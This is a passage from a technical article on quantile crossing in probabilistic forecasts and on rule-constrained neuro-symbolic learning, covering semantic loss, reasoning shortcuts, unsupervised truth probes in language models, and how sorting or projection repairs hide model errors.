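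In a better test from the same paper, the researchers kept the pretrained models fixed and changed only the final layer. They trained four kinds of output on the same data: separate quantiles, a bell curve, a heavier-tailed Student's t-distribution, and a mixture of several distributions. Only the separate quantiles can cross, yet they were about as well calibrated as the Student's t-distribution and the mixture, so guaranteeing order brought no visible benefit. The shape of the predicted distribution did matter, since the bell curve was less well calibrated and consistently too wide.

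Chronos-2 provides similar evidence. Ansari and colleagues compared it with other models that predict extreme quantiles, using 90%, 95% and 98% intervals on three collections of forecasting tasks. Chronos-2 came first in 23 of 24 comparisons, even though its published design includes no step for ordering the quantiles. Some comparisons used the weighted interval score, which also rewards sharpness, but the others measured coverage error directly.

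Choosing a model by pinball loss alone can mean choosing one with poor coverage. On the glucose data, ARIMA had the lowest loss of the seven methods but the worst coverage. Its loss was slightly lower than TiRex's, but its calibration error was more than four times as large.

On the patent data, the share of outcomes that fell within Chronos-Bolt's intervals was only 2.8 percentage points too low, but its quantiles were off by 17.6 points on average. Errors in opposite directions must have cancelled between the two ends of the intervals or between different series.

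Long-range forecasts can have quantiles that never cross and still be seriously overconfident. Some models predict only a short stretch at a time, so to forecast further ahead they must use their own forecasts as input. *Beyond Accuracy* compared two ways of doing this over 256 time steps. One follows 100 randomly drawn futures, and the other continues separately from each predicted quantile and then pools the results. Both take the final quantiles from a list of forecast values, so the quantiles cannot cross, but both produced intervals that were too narrow. When models used the second method and predicted 16 or 32 steps at a time, the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals was often more than 15 percentage points too low.

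## Networks that satisfy a logical rule with the wrong content

Classifiers, like forecasters, can break logical rules. If a network gives a photograph an 80% probability of showing a cat and a 50% probability of showing an animal, it violates the containment rule, since every cat is an animal. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, a field that combines neural networks with logic, have found ways to build such rules into a network. The outputs then satisfy the rules, but the output labeled "cat" may still respond to something other than cats.

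### Imposing a rule

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add a training penalty that depends on how likely the outputs are to satisfy the rule. They treat the outputs $p_1,\dots,p_n$ as probabilities of independent labels, add up the probabilities of all permitted combinations $y$, and take the negative logarithm:

$$L=-\log\sum_{y\ \text{permitted}}\ \prod_{i:\,y_i=1}p_i\prod_{i:\,y_i=0}(1-p_i).$$

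For the photograph, the only forbidden combination is "cat" without "animal", which has probability $0.8\times0.5=0.4$. The rule holds with probability 0.6, so the semantic loss is $-\log 0.6\approx0.51$. Training reduces this loss by lowering the probability of "cat" and raising that of "animal", regardless of which is wrong.

Semantic loss penalizes some coherent probabilities. For example, giving both "cat" and "animal" a probability of 50% is coherent, because any animal in the photograph could be a cat. But the formula treats the labels as independent, so it puts 25% on the forbidden combination of "cat" without "animal" and gives a loss of 0.29. The loss reaches zero only when "cat" is at 0% or "animal" is at 100%, so it also pushes the network towards certainty.

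A penalty cannot guarantee that the network will obey the rule on new photographs, but an output layer can. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, start from a distribution $q$ over whole combinations of labels, set the forbidden ones to zero and rescale the rest:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,c(y)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}q(y\mid x)\,c(y),$$

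where $c(y)$ is 1 for a permitted combination and 0 for a forbidden one.

| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and animal | 0.40 | 0.667 |
| Animal, not cat | 0.10 | 0.167 |
| Cat, not animal | 0.40 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.167 |

The probability of "cat" is now 67% and that of "animal" 83%. If the rule is true, the logarithmic penalty on the whole combination of labels falls by 0.51, which is exactly the semantic loss, whatever the photograph shows, because the layer divides every permitted probability by 0.6. The total penalty on the separate labels can still rise. If neither label applies, their total Brier penalty rises from 0.89 to 1.14, whereas moving the two original probabilities to the nearest pair that satisfies the rule, measured by squared distance, would lower it to 0.845.

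The sum $Z(x)$ can have exponentially many terms, so Ahmed and colleagues compile the rule into a circuit that computes the sum compactly. *Casper* (2026) also addresses scale, and proposes a projection layer meant to guarantee compliance on large problems without custom engineering for each one.

Rules are most useful when labelled data are scarce. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, with the rule that every image shows exactly one digit. Its accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 78.5% for the same network trained only on the labelled images. Replacing the rule with a penalty for uncertain predictions still gave 96.3%, so much of the gain came from making the network more confident. With labels for all the images, the rule made almost no difference.

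The 100 labels were still essential. Swapping the outputs for 3 and 8 would not change the semantic loss, so only the labelled images determine which output stands for which digit.

### Searching for truth by negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to replace labels with a consistency rule. They wanted to recover correct answers from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text, even when its output is wrong. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

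1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activations for each text, and subtract the average over all texts with the same answer, so that the final word itself is harder to detect.
3. Train a probe, here a small linear classifier, that converts the activations into a probability of being true: $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text.
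4. Answer "yes" if the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ is above one half.

The probe learns by minimising a loss that contains no correct answers:

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[(p_i^+ + p_i^- -1)^2+\min\{p_i^+,p_i^-\}^2\Big].$$

The first term is twice the squared distance from the two probabilities to the coherent set. The second prevents the probe from satisfying the rule by giving 50% to everything.

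Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy did not fall.

Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features other than truth would be consistent across negations. Falsehood is one exception, because exchanging $p^+$ and $p^-$ leaves the loss unchanged. They therefore scored each probe in whichever direction gave the higher accuracy.

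Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve zero loss by reporting any binary property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If the probe gives $p^+=h(q)$ and $p^-=1-h(q)$, the two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The probe's answer is then $h(q)$. For $n$ questions, all $2^n$ possible lists of answers therefore achieve zero loss.

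Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing both probabilities with their complements reverses the probe's answer to a question but leaves their sum equally far from one. With a symmetrical version of the loss's second term, the loss doesn't change either. Making this replacement on selected questions can therefore turn any probe into one that gives any desired answers with the same loss.

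The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe. A linear probe cannot represent every property, and truth might be easier to find than the alternatives. So Farquhar and colleagues tested what the method learns in practice. They took film reviews that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, had to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

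A more realistic distraction had a similar effect. When the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. In another test, Alice answered correctly except about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies, though they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values.

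Two standard methods that don't use consistency, principal component analysis and clustering, also picked out the added word and Alice's stated opinion. Principal component analysis also made similar predictions to CCS on ordinary prompts. This suggests that CCS mostly finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which in ordinary prompts may well be the right answer. Probes trained on correct answers worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the relevant information.

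*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes normalising activations within clusters to suppress distracting features. This can change which feature training finds, but any feature that remains can still satisfy the loss.

### Right sums from misread digits

The same ambiguity can arise in a network that learns from correct labels, if those labels describe only the final result. Many neuro-symbolic models have two stages. A network first reads intermediate concepts from the input, such as the digits in two images, and a fixed rule $\beta$ then computes the final label, such as their sum. DeepProbLog, a widely used system, gives each label the total probability of the concept combinations that produce it:

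$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c:\,\beta(c)=y}p(c\mid x).$$

Concept labels are expensive, so the training data usually contain only final labels.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network learns to add two digits from two training cases. Images of a 4 and a 5 are labelled with their sum, 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 are labelled 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right but misreads all four digits. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the model satisfies the rule and predicts the label while misreading the concepts. There are ten ways to split 9 into two digits and six ways to split 5, so 60 readings of the four digits fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong.

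Real networks learn such readings. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of model on 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can confuse even digits with odd ones and still get the sums right, since 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 both make 12. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100.

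| Model | Labels | Concepts | Concepts, after adding concept labels | Concepts, after adding concept labels and an entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 88.0 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 21.5 | 41.5 |
| Logic tensor networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 98.6 |

Without a remedy, the network trained with semantic loss got almost every sum right but misread nearly every digit. No one could have detected the problem from its label accuracy.

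Misclassified concepts become dangerous when someone reuses them under another rule. In the BDD-OIA driving dataset, a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, so a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops correctly. If an ambulance allowed to cross red lights in an emergency used the same network, it could drive on with pedestrians in the road. On this dataset, DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 71.4 for driving decisions but 39.4 for the concepts behind them.

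### When a rule identifies the concepts

Let $g$ be the true concepts in an input and $\alpha(g)$ the concepts that a network reads. The labels cannot expose a misreading if

$$\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}.$$

A rule identifies the right content if correct reading is the only $\alpha$ the network can represent that satisfies this equation. Marconato and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that, under this condition, any network that fits the labels perfectly also reads the concepts correctly. The theorem assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the model gains nothing by dividing its probability between concepts with different labels. DeepProbLog satisfies the last assumption.

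With two yes-or-no concepts, $C_1$ and $C_2$, the label $2C_1+C_2$ takes a different value for each of the four combinations, so if all four occur in training, correct labels require correct concepts. The label "$C_1$ or $C_2$" is the same for three of the combinations, so a network can confuse those three and still label every example correctly. If nothing else constrains the network, it can map the three combinations to one another in $3^3=27$ ways, 26 of which are wrong. More data of the same kind would not rule out the wrong mappings, because they all produce correct labels.

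Restricting the network can allow a weaker rule to determine the correct content. In tests with all 100 digit pairs, Marconato and colleagues (2023) found shortcuts in 83% to 100% of well-fitted networks that read both digits together, but in none that read each digit separately. If the same function reads every image, the sums of pairs such as 4 + 4 and 5 + 5 determine the digits, because no two digits have the same double. Even with this restriction, a network that learns only from whether two bits differ can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, because reversing both bits never changes the answer.

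Other remedies add information. The table shows how many readings remain possible in the example with two sums if the network reads each digit separately and in the same way every time.

| Information in training | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The sums and the products | 4 |
| The sums, and concept labels for the 5 and the 3 | 1 |
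| The sums, and two more pairs, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

In these two cases, the sums and products together still allow an incorrect reading, because exchanging 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. The 2025 overview is therefore wrong to state that they leave only the correct reading. An extra task can still be very effective when the training pairs break such symmetries. In a 2023 experiment with three pairs, the network with semantic loss had a concept score of 0.0 when it learned only sums, 76.1 with only products, and 99.8 with both.

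Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but on their own they helped little with even and odd digits, presumably because they covered only some of the digits. The best results required both the labels and an entropy term that encouraged the network to use all ten digits. On the driving data, concept labels raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the label score from 71.4 to 68.2. Some of these concept labels were wrong, especially those needed for left turns.

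*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses prototypes to reduce the number of concept labels needed. A few labelled examples of each concept define a typical location in the network's internal representation, and the model assigns new inputs to the nearest one. If the concepts form separate clusters, this removes as many shortcuts as full concept labels would. Separate clusters are plausible for digits and simple shapes, but on the driving data neither prototypes nor concept labels prevented all shortcuts.

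*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and uses a logic solver to check, before training, whether a set of rules allows only the intended reading. Checking that no two concepts can be swapped is not enough, because more complicated rearrangements may still satisfy the rules. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) encodes rules and constraints in a single matrix and finds that how a model connects logic to the network strongly affects which shortcuts it learns.

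The same condition explains why CCS fails to identify truth. Reversing every answer never breaks the negation rule, so that rule alone can't distinguish true answers from their opposites. Burns and colleagues suggest using conjunctions to find the right direction, which would work in principle. If one statement is true and another is false, "both are true" is false. Reversing all three answers would make the conjunction true while one of its parts is false, which breaks the rule for conjunctions. But Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to remain even with more logical rules, because a language model can also represent other people's beliefs. False but consistent beliefs would pass every logical test, so distinguishing them from the truth requires some information about the world.

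### Confidence in a wrong reading

A model that cannot tell two readings apart should be uncertain between them, but standard training makes it certain of one. Suppose a network is given images of a 4 and a 5, labelled only with their sum, 9, and has no basis for favouring "4 then 5" over "5 then 4". Most networks predict each digit independently, so this one would give each image a 50% chance of being a 4 and a 50% chance of being a 5. It would therefore put only 50% on a sum of 9, and 25% each on 8 and 10. The network can raise the probability of 9 to 100% by becoming certain of either order, and the labels don't favour the correct one.

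In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) tested models on sums of the digits 0 to 4. Three kinds of model predicted at least 90% of the sums correctly but only about 43% of the concepts, which here are the individual digits. Their calibration error was 1 to 2 percentage points for the sums and about 70 for the concepts. At 43% accuracy, complete confidence would produce an error of only 57 points, so the calibration figure probably treats both digits as one prediction. On pairs of digits that were not in the training data, the models got almost every sum wrong while remaining highly confident.

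BEARS, a proposed remedy, trains five to ten networks one after another. The training rewards each network for predicting the labels correctly and for interpreting the concepts differently from the earlier networks. The final model averages their predictions. If one network assigns 100% probability to "4 then 5" and another assigns 100% to "5 then 4", the average gives each order 50% and still puts 100% on a sum of 9. A single network with independent outputs cannot represent this distribution.

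BEARS lowered the concepts' calibration error to between 36 and 38 points. A standard ensemble, which also encourages its members to differ but does so without using the rule, only reached between 64 and 69. On the driving data, BEARS reduced the error from 84 to 58 points. These are large improvements, but the concept probabilities are still too poorly calibrated to take at face value. BEARS also raised the calibration error of DeepProbLog's sums from 2 points to 9.

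*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) derives the ideal that such ensembles approximate, which is to assign equal probability to all readings that the data cannot distinguish. This is a sensible default when there is no other evidence. In practice, an ensemble can express an ambiguity only if its members disagree about it. If every member classifies pedestrians as red lights, averaging their outputs will neither correct the error nor reduce the confidence.

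The uncertainty is most useful for deciding which concepts a person should label. In a test with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog with BEARS passed 90% concept accuracy after 50 label requests, each for an object whose concepts were most uncertain. Without BEARS, choosing objects by the model's own uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random, and accuracy levelled off at about 75%.

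## What a violation reveals and what a repair hides

If a model puts the 95% quantile of tomorrow's bed demand at 30 and the 99% quantile at 22, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong by 4 beds or more. Let $q_{0.95}$ and $q_{0.99}$ be the true quantiles. The amount by which 30 is too high and the amount by which 22 is too low add up to

$$(30-q_{0.95})+(q_{0.99}-22)=8+(q_{0.99}-q_{0.95})\ \ge\ 8,$$

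because true quantiles are in order. Two errors that add up to 8 or more cannot both be below 4. In general, a crossing of size $d$ proves an error of at least $d/2$. If the true quantiles are $g$ apart, the bound rises to $(d+g)/2$, so a manager who knows from past winters that these two levels are at least 6 beds apart can infer an error of at least 7 beds.

With more than two levels, the bound is half the largest drop from any level to any higher one. Forecasts of 30, 26 and 22 beds at the 95%, 97.5% and 99% levels drop by only 4 at each step but by 8 overall, so the bound is still 4. Any repair that puts them in order must move at least one value by 4 beds or more, and setting all three to 26 moves none by more than 4.

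The largest error must be at least half the largest drop. Arbitrage profit sets the same kind of minimum for the largest error in a list of event probabilities.

Neither number is an upper bound on the error. Adding 1,000 beds to every quantile leaves the gaps between quantiles unchanged, so no check of their order can detect the shift. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. The arbitrage profit available against her is zero, the same as against a model that has memorised the outcomes. If returns reach the top range on about 16% of days, as a bell curve implies, her Brier score on their 14 events would be about 0.48. The worst of the 15 language models they tested scored 0.2157.

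A crossing also doesn't always occur where the model is most wrong. In the earlier example of straight lines fitted with unlimited data to true quantiles of $\pm0.8x^2$, the lines cross by 0.048 at $x=0$. Each is off by 0.024 there, the minimum error that a crossing of this size implies. At $x=1$ the lines are in the right order, but each is off by 0.235, almost ten times as much. A repair that changes only crossed forecasts leaves the error at $x=1$ unchanged.

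### How much error survives sorting

Sorting removes little of the error even where the curves cross. In the simulation based on Engel's household budgets, Chernozhukov and colleagues sorted the fitted curves from 1,000 samples of 235 households. They compared the sorted and unsorted curves with the true curve at an income of 452, where the lines fitted to the real data cross.

| Error across quantile levels | Right model, original → sorted | Wrong model, original → sorted |
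|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 6.79 → 6.61 | 7.33 → 7.02 |
| Root mean square error | 7.99 → 7.69 | 8.72 → 8.20 |
| Largest error | 17.14 → 15.32 | 19.44 → 16.44 |

Sorting reduces the average absolute error by about 3% under the right model and 4% under the wrong one, and the largest error by 11% and 15%, respectively. On average, the wrong model is still less accurate after sorting than the right model is before it.

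Sorting also makes the two models harder to tell apart. The difference between their average errors shrinks from 0.54 to 0.41, and the difference between their largest errors shrinks from 2.30 to 1.12. This comparison is rough because the two designs have different true curves. Still, an analyst who sees only the sorted forecasts has less evidence that one model is wrong than an analyst who also sees the raw ones.

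### Standard errors after sorting

Chernozhukov and colleagues also worked out how sorting affects confidence bands. For a fixed input, let $Q(u)$ be the population curve (the fit with unlimited data) and $\hat Q(u)$ the estimate from $n$ cases. They assume that the scaled estimation error approaches a continuous random curve $G$:

$$\sqrt n\,\big(\hat Q(u)-Q(u)\big)\Rightarrow G(u).$$

If $Q$ rises at every level, the sorted estimate has the same limit as the raw one. Errors of size $1/\sqrt n$ can reverse the order of estimates only at levels about $1/\sqrt n$ apart. The errors at such close levels are nearly equal, so swapping the estimates changes the curve very little. Confidence bands for the raw curve therefore remain valid for the sorted one. For the same reason, sorting hardly improves accuracy in large samples when the population curve is in order.

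If $Q$ falls over some range of levels, the sorted estimate approaches a different curve, the sorted population curve $Q^*$, which need not equal the true quantiles either. Its error also mixes errors from several levels. If $u_1,\dots,u_K$ are the levels at which $Q$ takes the value $Q^*(u)$, then

$$\sqrt n\,\big(\hat Q^*(u)-Q^*(u)\big)\Rightarrow\frac{\sum_k G(u_k)/|Q'(u_k)|}{\sum_k 1/|Q'(u_k)|}.$$

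Their example is $Q(u)=5\big(u+\sin(2\pi u)/\pi\big)$, which decreases between levels 1/3 and 2/3. This curve equals 2.5 at levels of about 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, where its slopes are about 8.2, −5 and 8.2. Sorting leaves the median at 2.5, but the error in the sorted median is a weighted average of the raw curve's errors at those three levels, with weights of about 27.5%, 45% and 27.5%. If the three errors were independent and equally large, the sorted median would have a standard error about 40% smaller than the raw one. An analyst who kept the raw standard error would misstate the sorted median's precision, and even the correct standard error would describe an estimate of the wrong curve.

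The formula fails where the raw curve changes direction, because its slope there is zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore exclude the neighbourhood of those points or average the curve over nearby levels.

The raw and sorted estimates converge to the same curve if the population curve is ordered, and to different curves otherwise. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore reject the hypothesis that the population curve is ordered if the sorted estimate leaves the confidence band around the raw one at any level or input. The band must cover all levels at once. The test takes almost no extra computation, but it is conservative. It detects a disordered population curve only if sorting moves some value outside the band, and the band is wide when there is little data.

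### The traces of each remedy

Sorting leaves the least evidence of a violation. It changes the ward forecast of 10, 16 and 13 beds to 10, 13 and 16, which looks like any other forecast. The value now labelled 90% came from the 75% model, but nobody can see that without the original order.

On a dense grid of levels, sorting leaves a fainter sign of the violation. The density of the sorted forecast at any value is the sum of $1/|Q'(u_k)|$ over the levels $u_k$ at which the raw curve takes that value. The density spikes at values where the raw curve turns, because the curve's slope approaches zero there. In the sine example, the spikes are at about 1.96 and 3.04. A forecaster with 99 sorted levels who finds two unexplained spikes should check whether the raw curve decreased between those two values.

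Isotonic projection leaves ties, such as the two values of 14.5 beds in the repaired ward forecast. A tie at zero can be genuine on a ward that is often empty, but a tie at 14.5 cannot, because demand is a whole number. The tie shows where the values crossed but not by how much, since projection would also turn 14.6 and 14.4 into two values of 14.5. Projection leaves similar signs in event probabilities. An event may have exactly the same probability as a broader event that contains it, or a possible event may have a probability of exactly zero.

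When a network is built so that its quantiles cannot cross, the only sign of a would-be crossing is a gap close to zero. The gap may also be that narrow because the outcome really is predictable, and not because training pushed together two quantiles that the network could not reverse. Held-out outcomes help to decide between these explanations. If the 75% and 90% quantiles are right, 15% of outcomes should fall between them, however narrow the gap. Among 400 held-out cases with very narrow gaps, that is about 60 outcomes, so if only 8 fell there, the gaps would be too narrow. This alone would not prove that the quantiles would have crossed without the constraint. A modeller can find that out only by training a second network without it.

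After a joint fit, some constraints are active, meaning that the fitted quantiles only just satisfy them. Each constraint has a multiplier, which measures how fast the training loss would fall if the modeller loosened the constraint slightly. The multiplier is zero for a constraint that has no effect. Chang notes that multipliers accumulate at the active constraints and so identify the crossing points. If the software saves the multipliers, they can therefore show where the conflicts are. They do not show where the constraints made the fit worse, because moving one end of a straight line also moves the other. Under the condition that Bondell and colleagues use, the conflict may even lie at a corner of the input box that resembles no real case.

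### Telling noise from a wrong model

*Bootstrap inference for quantile-based modal regression* (2020), citing Koenker, treats a significant number of crossings as a sign of a wrong model. The count alone is weak evidence, because a forecast with a hundred closely spaced levels can easily contain a crossing even if every reversal is tiny. The same paper notes that under a correct model, the repaired and raw estimates agree with a probability that approaches one as the data grow. It is therefore more useful to know how large the corrections are and whether they persist. A forecaster can find out in five steps:

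1. Keep the raw output alongside the repaired version. De Leon, Prado and Sansó (2026), in *Bayesian Quantile Deep Echo State Networks for Nonlinear Time Series*, note that sorting and isotonic projection enforce order in the displayed quantile curve after fitting. The absence of crossings in that curve therefore gives no indication of how far the raw one was from order. Keep a count of the raw crossings as well, together with the average and largest adjustment.

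2. Record where the corrections occur, by input as well as by level. The software manual R Documentation's *Diagnose Quantile Crossing* describes a function that separates two kinds. A crossing is local if the implied density is negative at a level that corresponds to an observed outcome, and global if it is negative anywhere on a grid of about 1,000 levels. A crossing that is only global may be far from any outcome that has occurred.

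3. Refit the model on a quarter of the data, half of it and all of it, and compare the corrections at the same inputs and levels. Corrections due to noise should shrink, as the bound from *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* implies. In the straight-line example, by contrast, the crossing at $x=0$ settles at 0.048 however much data the modeller adds. For neural networks, a persistent crossing may also mean that training stopped too early.

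4. Fit a richer model and compare the pinball loss on held-out cases. The number of crossings is a poor criterion here, because a richer model has noisier estimates and may cross more often even if it is closer to the truth. In the straight-line example, adding $x^2$ as a predictor removes both the crossing at $x=0$ and the much larger error at $x=1$.

5. Measure coverage separately for the forecasts that the repair changed, both before and after the change. The crossing depends only on the forecast, so selecting these cases does not bias the result. The difficulty is their number. With 100 affected cases, the observed coverage of a 90% quantile has a standard error of 3 percentage points, enough to detect a true coverage of 80% but not one of 87%. If 2% of forecasts cross, finding 100 such cases takes a test set of about 5,000.

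### Wrong models in finance and education

A study of stock returns shows that a few crossings can accompany a much wider error. *Quantile Spacings* (Schmidt and Zhu, 2016) forecasts seven quantiles of the daily return on the S&P 500, from 1% to 99%, over 6,300 trading days between 1986 and 2010. The predictors were three interest-rate measures and the logarithm of the VXO, an index of the volatility implied by option prices. An ordinary linear model's quantiles crossed about 3% of the time.

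Schmidt and Zhu compared the linear model with one that starts from the median and adds or subtracts positive gaps. The logarithm of each gap is linear in the same predictors, so both models have the same number of parameters. The gap model's pinball loss was about 1% lower over all levels and about 10% lower at the 99% level. It also did better on new data at most levels, most clearly at the 1% level, even though the linear model's quantiles crossed there on fewer than 2% of days. Schmidt and Zhu conclude that the crossings do not explain the improvement and that the gap model may capture a nonlinear pattern in the data.

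Their estimates suggest that the gaps grow roughly in proportion to the VXO, which a straight line in the logarithm of the VXO cannot reproduce. Such a line is too low at both ends of the range, and on calm days it can predict a negative gap, which is a crossing. The wrong shape could therefore account for both the crossings and the poor fit elsewhere. Sorting would have changed only the few crossed forecasts.

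Quantile forecasts of market risk can also cross because they respond to news at different speeds. A CAViaR model estimates value at risk, a quantile of the loss distribution, and lets each quantile depend on its own past value. *Crossing penalised CAViaR* (2025) explains that some quantiles may adjust faster than others and so cross them. Suppose a bank's 95% and 99% quantiles of daily losses are 2% and 3.5% of its portfolio. After a shock, the 95% quantile jumps to 4.5% while the 99% quantile rises only to 4%. Sorting swaps the two values, so the 99% quantile becomes 4.5%. But if the 95% forecast was right, losses will exceed 4.5% on one day in twenty, five times as often as they should for a 99% quantile. The bank would still be underestimating its extreme losses, because sorting doesn't correct the 99% quantile's slow reaction.

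In school testing, crossings can reveal a limit of the test itself. Chang attributes the crossings among pupils with high earlier scores to ceiling effects, which arise because nobody can score above the maximum. If 30% of these pupils get the maximum score, every quantile above the 70% level equals that maximum. A model that forces a small distance between neighbouring quantiles will still separate them. Small errors in the fitted curves then determine whether a pupil with full marks receives a growth percentile of 75 or 95. The test contains no information to decide between the two, so reporting a range from 70 to 99 would be more honest.

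Other crossings look like noise. Chernozhukov and colleagues applied their band test to estimates of how service in the Vietnam War affected men's later earnings. The estimates used the draft lottery to separate the effect of service from other differences between veterans and non-veterans. The quantile curves were out of order, which could have been due to sampling error or to a failure of the assumptions about the lottery. For the roughly 9,200 non-veterans, the sorted curve stayed inside the raw 90% band at all 99 levels. The irregularities were worse among the 2,461 veterans, as expected from sampling error. This is reasonable evidence for noise. It also avoids a circularity in the Engel analysis, because the raw band does not assume an ordered population curve.

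In macroeconomics, repair carries the opposite risk of erasing a real difference. *Momentum Informed Inflation-at-Risk* (2024) lists insufficient data and a wrong model as possible causes of quantile crossing, and uses constraints to prevent it. It applies them only to observations relevant to inflation's current momentum, because enforcing order over all the data would shrink the differences between quantiles too much. Economists often want to measure those differences, for example to see whether a shock raises the risk of very high inflation more than it raises the median.

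Medical forecasts can be badly biased even when their quantiles don't cross. The ordered survival model of Huang and colleagues overestimated the number of deaths in a breast-cancer dataset by about a fifth, and checking the order of its quantiles would not have revealed the error.

### Whether to publish the violation

The case for always enforcing order is that people and programs need numbers they can use. The guarantees on total loss and total distance from the truth also give a user who needs the whole forecast little reason to prefer the raw version. Chernozhukov and colleagues conclude from the guarantee on distance that analysts should prefer sorted estimates to the original ones. In the same paper, they call a disordered population curve "a rather obvious sign of specification error" and advise analysts to detect and avoid it. An analyst can follow both pieces of advice by running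 the test before discarding the raw curve.

The main argument for leaving violations visible is that they signal a problem before any outcome is known. When a pipeline repairs every forecast automatically, its developers may never learn that the share of crossed forecasts has risen from 1% to 40%. If a competition scores only repaired forecasts, its entrants also have less reason to find out why their models produce crossed ones.

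Raw forecasts can also help with a decision. If a model forecasts 30 beds at the 95% level and 22 at the 99% level, a manager for whom a shortage would be very harmful might prepare at least 30, because the true 99% quantile must be at least that high if the 95% forecast is right. Isotonic projection would give her 26 at both levels and hide the reason for caution. Sorting would give her 30 at the 99% level but hide the model's original prediction of 22.

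Chang objects to sorting when most forecasts need it, because it then amounts to "reconstruction rather than adjustment", and argues that frequent crossing means the model has failed to capture the shape of the data. That is a good reason to investigate the model, but not to prefer a constrained fit. The constraint removes the same warning sign earlier, during fitting, so a modeller who never fits the quantiles separately will not see how many would have crossed. In Chang's simulation, the constrained forecasts were also much less accurate than the sorted ones.

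A model whose form prevents crossing can also hide a wrong assumption. Schmidt and Zhu criticise most remedies for assuming that the linear model is right, but forecasts from their gap model cannot cross even when its own form is wrong. They tested it on simulated data in which a predictor had a V-shaped effect that neither the gap model nor a straight line could represent. The gap model's average error was 0.341, compared with 0.334 for sorted straight lines, but its largest error was much smaller. Both sets of forecasts were in order, so only the unsorted straight lines could have shown a crossing.

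Quantile crossing is an unreliable warning that a model is wrong. Noise can cause it in small samples, and some badly wrong models, such as parallel lines fitted to data with growing spread, never produce it. But recording it takes no extra effort, so it is better to combine it with other tests than to delete it.

A forecaster can publish the repaired quantiles with a note about the error in the raw ones. For the forecast of 30 and 22, the published values would be 26 and 26, with a note that the raw quantiles crossed by 8 beds, so at least one was wrong by 4 or more. Programs can read the repaired values and ignore the note. The note should give half the largest drop rather than the distance a value moved, because that distance depends on the repair. Sorting moves each of these two values by 8 beds and projection moves each by 4, although the evidence of error is the same.

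The 4-bed correction is only a minimum, though readers could mistake it for a margin of error, and a correction of zero does not mean that the forecast is accurate. A forecaster should publish recent coverage next to the correction, preferably for similar inputs. The size of the correction also suggests when to withhold a forecast. A correction of 0.2 beds cannot matter to a manager, but if the raw and repaired values would lead her to open different numbers of beds, someone should check the model before the forecast is released.

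A network whose quantiles are ordered by construction has no raw crossings to report. Its developers could train a small unconstrained model on the same data and use it only as a diagnostic. If that model's quantiles cross by more than sampling error can explain, the inputs where they cross are good places to check the ordered network's coverage.
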